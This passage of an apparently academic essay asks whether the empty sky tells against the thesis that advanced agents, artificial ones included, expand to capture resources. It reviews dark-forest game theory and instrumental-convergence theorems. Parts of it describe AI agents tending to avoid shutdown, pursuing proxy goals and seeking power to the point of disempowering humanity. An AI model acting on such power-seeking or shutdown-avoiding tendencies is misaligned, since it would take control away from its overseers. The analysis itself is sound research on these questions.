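A preference for staying small would refute the thesis that advanced agents want to expand, but it would have to arise in every civilization and last. A physical limit on growth could more easily apply to all of them, but it would show only that agents can't expand as much as they want.

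Restraint could itself be a useful means to most goals. Suppose that any distant colony was likely to develop its own goals and turn on its founders, and that no precaution could prevent it. Capable agents with very different goals might then all stay at home. This would be consistent with the thesis that such agents converge on similar means, but not with the claim that they expand. The danger wouldn't explain why they left their own star's light uncollected, however, since they could enclose the star without sending anything beyond their control.

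## Strategic concealment and dark-forest reasoning

An agent that expects strangers to attack whatever they notice might forgo the energy from enclosing even its own star, because anyone with a good enough telescope could see the waste heat. Fear of losing control of distant colonies could not explain this restraint, since enclosing its own star requires no distant colonies.

### From deadly probes to the dark forest

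In his 1983 paper "The Great Silence", the astronomer David Brin reviewed explanations for the absence of aliens. One was "deadly probes", self-copying machines that travel between stars and destroy other civilizations. This idea later became known as the Berserker hypothesis, after a series of novels by Fred Saberhagen.

In *Too Damned Quiet?*, the physicist Kent (2011) focuses on the potential victims of predators and describes two mechanisms that could make them hard to see. The first is selection: if predators tend to wipe out conspicuous species, most survivors will be inconspicuous, whether because they hid on purpose, lacked the initiative to advertise themselves, or are so strange that predators don't recognize them as alive. The second is deliberate discretion, where a species considers the danger and decides to keep quiet.

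Selection works only if real predators are active over most of the Galaxy. Discretion could work even if no predator had ever existed, because it requires only fear, but every civilization has to be afraid. That requirement exposes discretion to the monocultural fallacy in a way that selection avoids.

Kent points out a problem with the selection argument. A predator that takes over a conspicuous planet risks being noticed itself, and if that risk deters all predators, conspicuous species are safe. Kent therefore proposes only that evolution has strongly suppressed conspicuousness among species with varying degrees of caution, not that every conspicuous species dies. Even a species that prefers to hide might destroy a neighbour that attracts attention, because that attention could bring predators to the area.

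The idea got its popular name from Liu Cixin's 2008 novel *The Dark Forest*, which compares civilizations to armed hunters creeping through a wood at night. The argument has five premises:

- Survival is a civilization's first need.
- Civilizations keep growing, but the amount of matter is fixed.
- Nobody can verify a stranger's intentions across light-years.
- A weak civilization's technology can leap ahead before anyone can respond.
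- Strikes are cheap and usually decisive.

Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* takes two axioms, that survival is a civilization's primary need and that civilizations keep growing while the total matter in the universe stays constant. *Dark Forest Theory* (Ou, 2026) shows that civilizations that satisfy both could still live in peace if they could check each other's intentions, enforce treaties or defend themselves easily. Ou's formal model doesn't include finite resources.

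The premise that a devastating strike would take few resources is fairly plausible when the target is a planet. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, calculates that a one-tonne object moving at half the speed of light carries as much energy as 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, about half the yield of the world's nuclear arsenal. A civilization scattered through many habitats would be much harder to destroy.

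### When hiding and striking pay

In Ou's game, each civilization first chooses whether to reveal itself or hide. If two civilizations locate each other, each then chooses whether to strike or wait.

The second stage is easier to solve first. Let M be the loss from being destroyed, K the price of a strike, *q* the chance that a strike succeeds, and *r* the chance that the other side attacks. A failed strike reveals the attacker, and the target's return strike also succeeds with probability *q*. The expected payoffs are:

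Wait: −*rq*M

Strike: −(1 − *q*)*q*M − K

Striking first is therefore better when:

*r* > 1 − *q* + K/(*q*M)

If being destroyed is far worse than having to launch a strike, the last term is negligible. When strikes succeed 95 percent of the time, striking is the better choice if the other side has more than a 5 percent chance of attacking. That chance has to exceed 50 percent if strikes succeed only half the time.

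If a share π of civilizations attacks whatever it finds, striking is the only equilibrium when π is above the threshold. When π is below it, waiting and striking are both equilibria, as long as the threshold is below 1. Both sides do better if both wait, but striking is the safer choice against an unpredictable stranger when *q*, the chance that a strike succeeds, is above (1 − π)/2. With π at 10 percent, striking becomes the safer choice once strikes succeed more than 45 percent of the time, and the only equilibrium once they succeed more than 90 percent.

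The novel reaches a stronger conclusion through a "chain of suspicion". I may be peaceful, but you may fear me, and I may fear your fear, until we are both certain of an attack. Ou shows that this argument works only with a special assumption, for example that when peaceful civilizations see a 10 percent chance of being attacked, 10 percent of them strike. If they all strike only when that chance reaches 30 percent, a 10 percent chance leads none of them to strike, and the chain stops.

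Hiding is easier to justify. Let B be the benefit of being visible and C the price of hiding. Hiding is better when:

(extra chance of being located) × (extra risk of destruction once located) × M > B + C

If visibility raises the chance of being located by 10 percentage points, and being located raises the risk of destruction by 5 points, hiding is the better choice when survival is worth more than 200 times the sum of B and C. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, reports that, according to game theory, civilizations should stay undetected. This advice assumes that the danger of annihilation outweighs the benefits of contact. For a civilization deciding whether to enclose its star, B includes nearly all the energy the star will ever give off.

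Ou's simulations also support hiding more strongly than striking. In one, 100 civilizations, a tenth of them hostile, pass on their strategies to successors, and strikes succeed 70 percent of the time. The share that broadcasts fell from 70 percent to 5 percent or less in every run. Among the non-hostile civilizations, the share that strikes fell to 2 percent or less, although the two-player game makes striking the safer choice. Most targets hadn't noticed the striker, so attacking them only added to its danger.

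In a second simulation, civilizations grow and learn from what they see. Peaceful civilizations attacked 68 percent of those they found that were at least five times smaller, but only 1 percent of their equals. Such attacks nearly stopped when the attacker's loss from a strike rose from 0.05 to 5 percent of the loss from being destroyed. So some danger is enough to make hiding worthwhile, while attacking also requires a small loss to the attacker and usually a much weaker target.

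### Strikes that fail, leave traces or miss survivors

In the basic game, a strike that destroys its target ends the danger. Suppose instead that even a successful strike has a chance *x* of bringing a fatal reply, from witnesses or from survivors on other stars. Ignoring the resources a strike uses, attacking first is then worthwhile only if *r* is above 1 − *q* + *x*. The table gives the lowest chance of attack that would justify striking first.

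| Chance that a strike succeeds | No later reply | 20% chance of a fatal reply | 50% chance of a fatal reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 25% | 55% |
| 70% | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% | Never pays |
| 30% | 70% | 90% | Never pays |

Korhonen thinks an attacker would face a high risk of retaliation. It has to identify every important target, hit them all, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and avoid provoking anyone else. An attacker that is 95 percent sure of each of these four things still faces an 18.5 percent chance of retaliation. At 90 percent, the chance is 34 percent.

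Distance makes this worse. Even if the Galaxy had a million evenly spread civilizations, they would be about 200 light-years apart, so an attacker's information would be at least 400 years old when its weapon arrived. A few survivors might also be enough to restore the threat. Five thousand people whose numbers grew by 1 percent a year would reach seven billion in about 1,400 years. (Korhonen gives 700 years, which would require 2 percent growth.)

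Korhonen compares these risks with nuclear deterrence, where the threat of losing a few cities seems to be enough to prevent an attack. But an attacker that expected to be attacked anyway would accept more risk. In the game, an 18.5 percent chance of retaliation wouldn't deter a civilization that saw a 50 percent chance of an equally deadly attack if it waited.

Ou's payoffs also assume that the first strike lands before the other side launches its own, but a strike takes at least a century to cross 100 light-years and can't stop anything the target launches in the meantime. By a rough calculation, if strikes succeed 90 percent of the time but prevent only a tenth of the attacks they were meant to, the threshold for striking rises from 10 to 53 percent.

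Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, examined sixteen treatments of first strikes and found that ten assume a complete list of players. In Dam's model, an agent that wants to survive as long as possible can never be sure it has found everyone nearby. In one example, where its neighbour is certain to keep attacking, the agent can expect to survive 2.63 of three turns if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. But striking is reliably the better choice only if the agent thinks the chance of an unseen party getting involved is at most 44.5 percent. Above that limit, some possible belief about the unseen parties makes another choice better. Over 200 later turns, the limit falls to 3.9 percent.

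The result undermines the rule of destroying whatever you find, because that rule is based only on the target. It doesn't show that restraint is wise, since unseen parties might help a striker as well as punish it. Dam describes a case where a strike attracts a weak attacker whose presence leads a stronger one to go elsewhere.

Smith, in *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, asks who would do the exterminating if everyone is hiding. Navarro and Pereau (2026), in *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, offer a possible answer in the volunteer's dilemma, where everyone benefits if somebody acts but each would rather leave it to others. As the number of civilizations grows, the chance that at least one strikes approaches 1 − c/v, where c is what a civilization loses by striking and v is what it gains from removing the threat. If the loss is a tenth of the gain, someone strikes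 about 90 percent of the time, although each civilization hardly ever does. But more civilizations also means more witnesses to a strike, which raises c.

### Living planets and loud neighbours

A civilization that hides its technology still can't hide the light its planet has already sent out. Oxygen has been building up in the Earth's atmosphere for more than two billion years, so distant astronomers could have suspected life here long before humans existed. Civilizations that attack others because they fear sudden technological growth would have reason to destroy living planets early, before anything on them can fight back. Korhonen asks why humanity still exists if aliens look for such planets.

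In *Self-Preservation and Information*, Lane suggests that hunters might spare a living planet because it is a rich source of information, study it secretly with probes, and destroy it only if it became dangerous. Korhonen thinks a hostile species would be following a deeply flawed strategy if it waited for a technological civilization to develop. Waiting would be less risky with probes already in place, but the hunters would first have to cover the Galaxy with machines.

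Earth's survival is weaker evidence against hunter civilisations than it seems, because nobody would be here to notice if they had destroyed Earth. Someone who accepts the Self-Indication Assumption should still count Earth's survival as evidence, because the assumption favours universes where more planets like Earth survive.

Finding aliens nearby might be reassuring for a similar reason. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) warned in *A Game of Stars* that first contact could become a Hobbesian trap, in which each side attacks because it fears the other. Jebari and Asker (2024) reply in *Saved by the Dark Forest* that one civilization close to us would suggest there are many more we haven't seen, and therefore some mechanism that keeps them from attacking.

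Civilizations might still hide from hunters that don't exist. But if fear is the only reason we see no megastructures, a single civilization without that fear can build visible ones. The first civilization in each galaxy would be the hardest to stop, because it has no local hunters. If every galaxy had produced a first civilization early enough to fill it, Wright and colleagues' limit of one full galaxy in 33,000 would mean that more than 99.99 percent of those civilizations stayed quiet or failed to expand for some other reason.

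Lane replies that civilizations need not all agree. If one believes in the dark forest and destroys the others it finds, the rest live in a dark forest whatever they believe. But it can only destroy civilizations within its reach, so every galaxy that would otherwise fill with visible megastructures needs such a civilization. In Lane's own proposal, surveillance probes with authority to act against threats spread through the Milky Way in about five million years. Like a galaxy-wide enforcer of restraint, an agent that did this would itself have expanded, though without using the starlight.

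### Spreading out as a defence

Fear can also be a reason to expand. *Exploration of M31 via Black-Hole Slingshots and the "Intergalactic Imperative"* (Gould, 2022) describes how spacecraft could use black holes to reach a tenth of the speed of light and travel to other galaxies. At that speed, they could reach about 500 galaxies like the Milky Way within a billion years.

Gould imagines a survey of the Milky Way that finds thousands of planets with complex life, or dozens with the ruins of advanced civilizations. Either discovery would suggest that dangerous expanders could easily arise in other galaxies. In Gould's view, the only way to block them would be to occupy every planet where they might gain a foothold, and then begin occupying neighbouring galaxies. Other civilizations would probably see this as hostile and might expand for the same reason.

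Gould also argues that hiding fails once somebody has thoroughly colonized a galaxy, because settlers don't need to pick up a signal to find their neighbours. Lane, by contrast, sees colonies as a risk, because an empire of 100 planets would be 100 times as observable as one planet, finding one of them would probably reveal the rest, and distant colonies might become enemies.

Spreading to more planets can make a civilization easier to find but less likely to go extinct, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each planet has a 1 percent chance of being found, finding one reveals all of them, and each strike independently succeeds 95 percent of the time. A civilization on one planet then has about a 1 percent chance of extinction. With 100 planets, it has a 63 percent chance of being found, but hunters who find it have only a 0.6 percent chance of destroying every planet, so its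 chance of extinction is about 0.4 percent. Repeated attacks or fighting between colonies would raise that figure, but survivors could also keep spreading.

An agent could also spread before anyone had time to react. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, even a swarm with a ten-thousandth of the power they assume could collect enough energy in about seven years to send small fusion-powered probes to every galaxy in reach. A hunter 1,000 light-years away would need at least 2,000 years to see the swarm and strike it.

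Very fast travel also makes surprise attacks easier. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) gives an example in which signals from a ship moving at nearly the speed of light arrive only 0.15 seconds before the ship. The paper treats such threats as a motive for hiding and for sending probes to destroy potential enemies first. A third response is to scatter copies of oneself widely, which doesn't depend on staying hidden.

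Agents that expand for defense wouldn't necessarily build Dyson spheres, since small outposts might be enough to hold planets or preserve copies of the agents. But if rivals with more energy could overpower those outposts, each side would have a military reason to capture more starlight.

### Survival against resources

An agent that left its star uncovered to avoid an attack would be giving up resources to survive, as would one that grew slowly for safety. Its behaviour therefore wouldn't refute the convergence thesis. But if nearly all advanced agents made the same choice, the expansion claim would be false.

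Lane derives concealment directly from these two goals, but only by treating information as the main resource worth seeking from other stars. Lane argues that transporting matter between stars would take more effort than producing it at home. That is a reason not to import materials, but it is no reason to waste the light of one's own star, which needs no such transport. Lane adds that an efficient civilization with a stable population would have little use for more energy, but that claim, like Corbet's similar one, contradicts the convergence thesis.

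The choice between hiding and capturing starlight depends on why an agent wants to survive. In Liu's argument, survival outranks everything else, while in Bostrom's it matters mainly because a destroyed agent can't pursue its goals. An agent that wanted as much energy as possible would gain little by surviving on almost none. If it hid for ten billion years, collecting energy at the rate humanity now uses it, it would collect only as much as a complete sphere around the Sun would in about four hours.

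A hiding agent might be able to use more energy without attracting attention. Turning 0.005 percent of a Sun-like star's light into heat at 300 K would make the star about 10 percent brighter at 22 microns, which hunters might mistake for dust. Over ten billion years, that would add up to 500,000 years of the star's full output. Hiding would then yield more energy than a visible Dyson sphere if the sphere would survive for less than 500,000 years. It might not last that long if there were hunters throughout the Galaxy, but it probably would if there were none nearby, and its owner could use the energy to defend itself and spread. Hiding would also be more attractive to an agent that cared mostly about continuing to exist, or that needed little energy for its goal.

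A commenter on *Dark Forest Theories*, an online discussion, objects that useful work is detectable, so a civilization can hide only by stunting its growth. Another replies that civilizations that refuse to hide get destroyed. That is true only if there are hunters to destroy them. A capable agent would look for evidence of hunters, and Kent suggests that a cautious species might watch for a long time before doing anything conspicuous. If it saw living planets and noisy civilizations survive for millions of years, it would have less and less reason to keep hiding. Hunters might disguise their attacks as self-destruction, but Kent notes that many such cases close together would look suspicious.

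Concealment is another way an agent could want resources and remain unseen, so it makes the empty sky somewhat weaker evidence against the convergence thesis. The effect is small, because danger varies from place to place and agents in safer places would have less reason to hide. If civilizations are rare, their rarity already explains the empty sky. A larger number of civilizations would mean more potential attackers to fear, but also many more chances for one civilization to spread before anyone can stop it.

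## Whether alien civilizations are a fair sample for artificial agents

If astronomers could show that thousands of civilizations had reached humanity's stage and that none had gone on to capture much starlight, we would know a good deal about evolved societies but less about artificial agents. This is because astronomers' reasons for expecting civilizations to expand mostly differ from theorists' reasons for expecting AI systems to do so.

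### Reproduction and goals

Astronomers usually start from reproduction. Wright and colleagues give a "physicist's definition" of life as matter that processes resources and energy to produce more of itself. Intelligent life, in their definition, can use energy to overcome local shortages. A barnacle can only eat what drifts past, but a whale can use energy to hunt, and people can desalinate sea water and fertilize fields.

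Life on Earth uses only about 5 percent of the available sunlight, mainly because fresh water, phosphorus and nitrogen are scarce in many sunlit places. An intelligent species can move water and nutrients to those places. Wright and colleagues argue that once such a species can leave its planet, energy is the only shortage it can't overcome. It could then keep growing until it uses most of the energy within reach.

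This argument assumes almost nothing about what anyone wants, and its first step also applies to mould growing in a dish. Wright and colleagues admit that their definition of life might include crystals. They use the definition to describe what a waste heat search can detect, and they accept that other kinds of intelligence may exist.

The AI theorists Omohundro and Bostrom argue that even a single agent that never reproduces would want more energy, because energy helps with nearly any goal.

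A finding that civilizations don't expand would therefore affect the two arguments differently. If aliens stayed few because they stopped having many children, the argument from reproduction would fail, but an AI with no offspring might still try to capture all of a star's energy. However, the convergence thesis is also supposed to cover evolved beings, since they have goals too. If thousands of civilizations had the means and time to capture starlight but didn't, it would be hard to maintain that almost any capable agent would.

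Without more evidence, we can't tell whether evolved societies are more or less likely to expand than artificial agents. Evolved beings have many goals at once and often feel they have enough, while an artificial agent might have one goal that it can never fully satisfy, which could make it more likely to expand. But evolution also gives living things a drive to reproduce, which an AI might lack.

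### What follows from goals alone

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) describes a model universe divided into regions. An agent assigns a value to the possible states of each region and tries to maximize the total. It can also collect resources in one region and use them in another. A "cheap lunch" is a plan that returns everything invested in it plus something extra, as solar panels eventually do.

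Suppose an agent doesn't care what happens in a region. If a cheap lunch there would let it achieve more value elsewhere than it could by any plan without the region's resources, every optimal plan takes resources from the region. The same can hold if the agent cares a little about the region. For example, if what happens there can change the total value by at most 5 units, and its resources would add 6 units elsewhere, the agent still takes them.

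The theorem requires that the agent can use extra energy. Collectors built around an unoccupied star soon gather more energy than it took to build them, but an agent that has already achieved everything it wants has no use for the surplus. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows exactly what each action will do, which excludes the risk that a distant colony will turn against it.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that move between a finite number of states and receive a reward in each. It defines a state's power as roughly how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many possible reward functions. To define what "most" goals favour, it takes any set of rewards and reassigns them among the states in every possible way. An action tends to be optimal if it is best in at least as many of these rearrangements as the alternative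 is.

For example, suppose an agent can stay at home, where only one lasting outcome is possible, or leave and choose among nine others. If all the rewards are drawn at random in the same way, leaving is best 90 percent of the time for an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, and 50 percent of the time for one that cares only about its next step.

Turner and colleagues prove that agents tend to keep their options open and, when only the long run matters, to avoid being shut down. They only conjecture that patient agents would accumulate resources. An action that leads to more power isn't always the better choice. In one of their examples, an action that leads to a power of 0.75 is optimal half as often as one that leads to a power of 0.67.

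### Wanting more and taking a star

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what a superintelligent agent with randomly selected desires would do. He finds that it would be biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and having more choices later. He finds no bias towards acquiring resources.

Gallow also distinguishes whether having something would help an agent from whether pursuing it would. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. An agent whose only goal is a short task, such as delivering a quart of milk as soon as possible, has no use for a detour to gather resources, including one to another star.

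Gallow's result differs from Benson-Tilsen and Soares's partly because of what the agents want for distant places. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's clearest theorem concerns an agent that values a region only for its resources and is otherwise indifferent to it. Gallow's agent can have a random preference about every detail of the world, so it might as easily dislike a galaxy full of collectors as like one. Indifference seems the more realistic assumption for agents with ordinary goals, such as winning chess games, because those goals include no preference about what happens to distant stars.

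Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's case requires an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. One candidate is raising the probability of achieving it. On that account, acquiring a second star would barely help Bostrom's agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips, but it might greatly help an agent trying to solve a problem of unlimited difficulty.

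In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue enough of it to permanently disempower humanity. He argues that the usual arguments don't establish the third. The claim that advanced agents expand similarly goes beyond the convergence thesis.

Some of Thorstad's other objections are weaker when applied to expansion into uninhabited star systems. He points out that people who want money don't usually rob banks, because they also care about fairness and other people's welfare. Taking the light of an uninhabited star harms nobody, so an agent with good morals might do it without hesitation. Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), raises the "wise fool problem", the complaint that theorists describe agents clever enough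 to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't. Müller and Cannon made the same complaint in 2021. It is also weaker when the target is an empty star.

His objection to counting outcomes is more relevant. He imagines Turner and colleagues' model with an added "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most agents tend to go there. In the example of the agent that can stay or leave, dividing life at home into 1,000 lasting outcomes would make staying best about 99 percent of the time. The count therefore depends on how finely the modeller divides the possibilities.

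Expansion avoids part of this problem if it adds options without removing any. An agent with collectors around another star might still be able to do everything at home that it could before. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses this idea to define power. One choice gives an agent more power than another if it makes available every probability distribution over outcomes that the other does, and some others too. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is then more likely to choose the option that gives it more power. If that option expands the possibilities in every direction, nearly every such agent would accept at least a small risk to get it.

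But most real choices close off some possibilities, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one a random agent will prefer. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the others equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25 percent. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome prefers the first option, while an agent that wants one particular outcome prefers the second, because the first would give it only an 11 percent chance.

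Tarsney concludes that convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power than about agents with many competitors. The first civilization in an empty galaxy might have such a chance. The theory's prediction is therefore clearest where civilizations are rare, but astronomers would have the fewest cases there to test it on.

| Source | Goals | Time and discounting | What the agents tend to do |
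|---|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | Separate values for each region, added together | Finite number of steps; only the final state counts; no discounting | Take useful resources from regions they don't care about |
| Turner and colleagues, on options | Any rewards, compared across rearrangements | Unlimited time; any discount rate, but only with strict symmetries | Keep options open |
| Turner and colleagues, on the long run | The same | Average reward over unlimited time; no discounting | Avoid shutdown and reach states with more lasting options |
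| Gallow | Random desires about how the world turns out | No separate discounting | Leave less to chance, keep their desires and gain later choices |
| Tarsney | Random values for final outcomes | Finite decisions; no separate discounting | Choose more power when the options can be ranked |

(Thorstad's 2024 summary has Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent adding up value over time, but in their paper only the final state counts.)

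These assumptions about time matter a great deal for expansion between stars. If an agent's goal concerns the state of its own planet in 100 years, a star 60 light-years away is useless as a source of energy, because sending a probe and getting energy back would take at least 120 years. Impatience has a similar effect. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, energy that arrives in ten years keeps about 90 percent of its value, and energy that arrives in 10,000 years keeps practically none. An impatient agent might start enclosing its own star and ignore most of the Galaxy. It would have to use resources on the first probes now, so Bostrom's reply that such an agent also discounts the resources needed for distant launches doesn't apply to them.

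A long expansion might also require stable goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper co-authored by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. The bias towards keeping desires that Gallow describes is compatible with this, because a bias is weaker than a requirement. If agents' goals drift, some would stop expanding, but others that had stayed at home would start.

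### Old civilizations might be machines

The difference between aliens and AI would matter less if most old civilizations were AI. The historian Steven Dick and the astronomer Seth Shostak have argued that they probably are. The astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio make the same case in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*. Chemistry limits the size and speed of organic brains, while electronic computers don't have the same limits. Humanity has had a technological civilization for a few thousand years at most, and Rees and Livio think machines may overtake it within another century or two and could then last for billions of years.

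If a civilization's organic stage lasts 10,000 years and its machine stage lasts a billion, an observer who looks at a random moment is about 100,000 times as likely to find machines as organic beings. The machines might not live on planets, since they don't need air or liquid water and might prefer to build in zero gravity.

If machines usually replace or outlast their makers, a search for old civilizations is mostly a search for artificial agents, and a finding that they don't expand would apply directly to AI. The argument can't show that any such machines exist.

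Rees and Livio don't think long-lived machines make the empty sky much more puzzling. They argue that natural selection favoured aggressive creatures, but that the later evolution of machines won't involve natural selection, so machines need not be aggressive or expansionist and might lead "quiet, contemplative lives".

That is a good reply to anyone who thinks expansion is inevitable, but as an explanation of an empty sky it is open to the same objection as Hart's contemplative aliens. Machines that copy themselves with occasional changes would also face the kind of competition Hanson describes. And the convergence thesis doesn't depend on selection, because even a contemplative machine might want more energy to think with. Rees and Livio also say that humans won't be able to understand such machines' motives, which makes it hard to be confident that the machines are quiet.

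### If AI ends civilizations early

In 2024 Michael Garrett, the astronomer who used radio data to check the G-HAT galaxies, proposed that AI could be the Great Filter. According to Centauri Dreams, he suggests that AI develops much faster than space travel, so disaster strikes before a civilization can settle a second planet. Technical civilizations would then last only 100 to 200 years. Settling several planets would help, partly because a civilization could test advanced AI in one place without endangering everyone.

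Centauri Dreams raises the question of what happens to the machines afterwards. Garrett writes that a machine civilization would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread throughout the Galaxy. He takes the absence of visible Type II and III civilizations as a sign that such machines are very rare or don't exist.

Grace pointed out that an expanding AI should be visible, so the proposal works only if the AI fails along with its makers or stays small. Only an AI that survived and stayed small would count against the claim that advanced agents expand. An AI that died in a war it helped to cause would be no evidence of what a surviving AI would want.

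The short lifetime makes this requirement very strict. In Garrett's scenario, a handful of civilizations exist in the Galaxy at any one time. If there are five and each lasts 200 years, a new one must appear every 40 years on average, or 250 million over ten billion years. If an AI from just one of them had survived and expanded, it could have filled the Galaxy.

The observer selection effect makes the Milky Way alone a biased test. But if the 100,000 galaxies that G-HAT searched produced civilizations at the same rate, they had about 25 trillion between them. If none of those galaxies had been filled, that would mean fewer than about one civilization in eight trillion leads to an AI that visibly fills its galaxy. A war might kill both sides most of the time, but it's hard to believe it would do so that reliably. Garrett's proposal works much better if civilizations are rare, but their rarity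 would then already explain most of why we don't see them.

### Zero cases and many cases

Astronomers know of no civilization besides humanity, which can't yet expand between stars. They have no examples of civilizations that could have expanded but stayed home. The lack of observed expansion therefore doesn't show that advanced civilizations choose not to expand.

Suppose someone starts by treating every value of the expansion probability, *q*, from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If they then learn of *N* independent civilizations that could have expanded and didn't, their average estimate of *q* becomes 1/(*N* + 2). The estimate stays at 50 percent if *N* is 0, but falls to about 8 percent if *N* is 10 and to 0.1 percent if *N* is 1,000.

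Now suppose they don't know *N* and think it equally likely to be zero or 1,000. If *N* were 1,000, the chance that none had expanded would be only about one in 1,000, averaged over all values of *q*. Seeing no expanders therefore makes them about 99.9 percent sure that *N* is zero, and their estimate of *q* stays close to 50 percent. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, however, humanity's existence favours an *N* of 1,000 by about 1,000 to one. This makes the two values of *N* about equally likely again, and the estimate of *q* falls to about 25 percent.

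Even a real list of quiet civilizations could mislead if its cases weren't independent. One civilization that had quietly settled a million star systems would still be one case. Separate civilizations might also build similar AI systems because they discovered the same methods. A thousand civilizations would provide only about as much information on the average as ten independent ones if the correlation between any two civilizations' choices were 0.1.

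Whether such a pattern applied to AI on Earth would depend on its cause. If physics or mathematics led every civilization to the same design, human engineers would probably arrive at it too. If all the quiet machines were copies of one ancestor, their behaviour would show little about machines built by anyone else.

The makers' choices also bias the sample. Thorstad objects that the theorems largely ignore designers, who will try to give AI systems acceptable goals. If aliens usually succeeded in building machines that leave the stars alone, the absence of visible megastructures would show that agents can be restrained, but not what they would do without restraint. That would help predict the behavior of human-made AI if people were likely to be as careful, but it wouldn't refute the claim that an agent tends to seek resources unless someone prevents it.

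### Evidence from existing AI systems

Experiments on AI systems avoid some of these problems, because researchers can count the cases and change the conditions. Thorstad describes one by Langosco di Langosco and colleagues (2022), who trained a simple agent to open chests with keys. The agent learned to value the keys for their own sake as well as for opening chests. When the researchers put it in an environment with many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

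Thorstad doubts that more capable systems would make such a crude mistake. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, and it refused on moral grounds. This is weak evidence about resource-seeking, because the model was only answering a question about an obviously terrible plan. A better test would give AI agents real chances to gather more money or computing power than a task requires, and would vary the task, the price and the supervision.

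Even a good test of today's systems would cover only a narrow sample of possible agents, because these systems learn largely from human writing and work under human control. A system that stops acquiring computing power once it has enough for a day's work might behave differently if it had a billion years and no competition for the stars.
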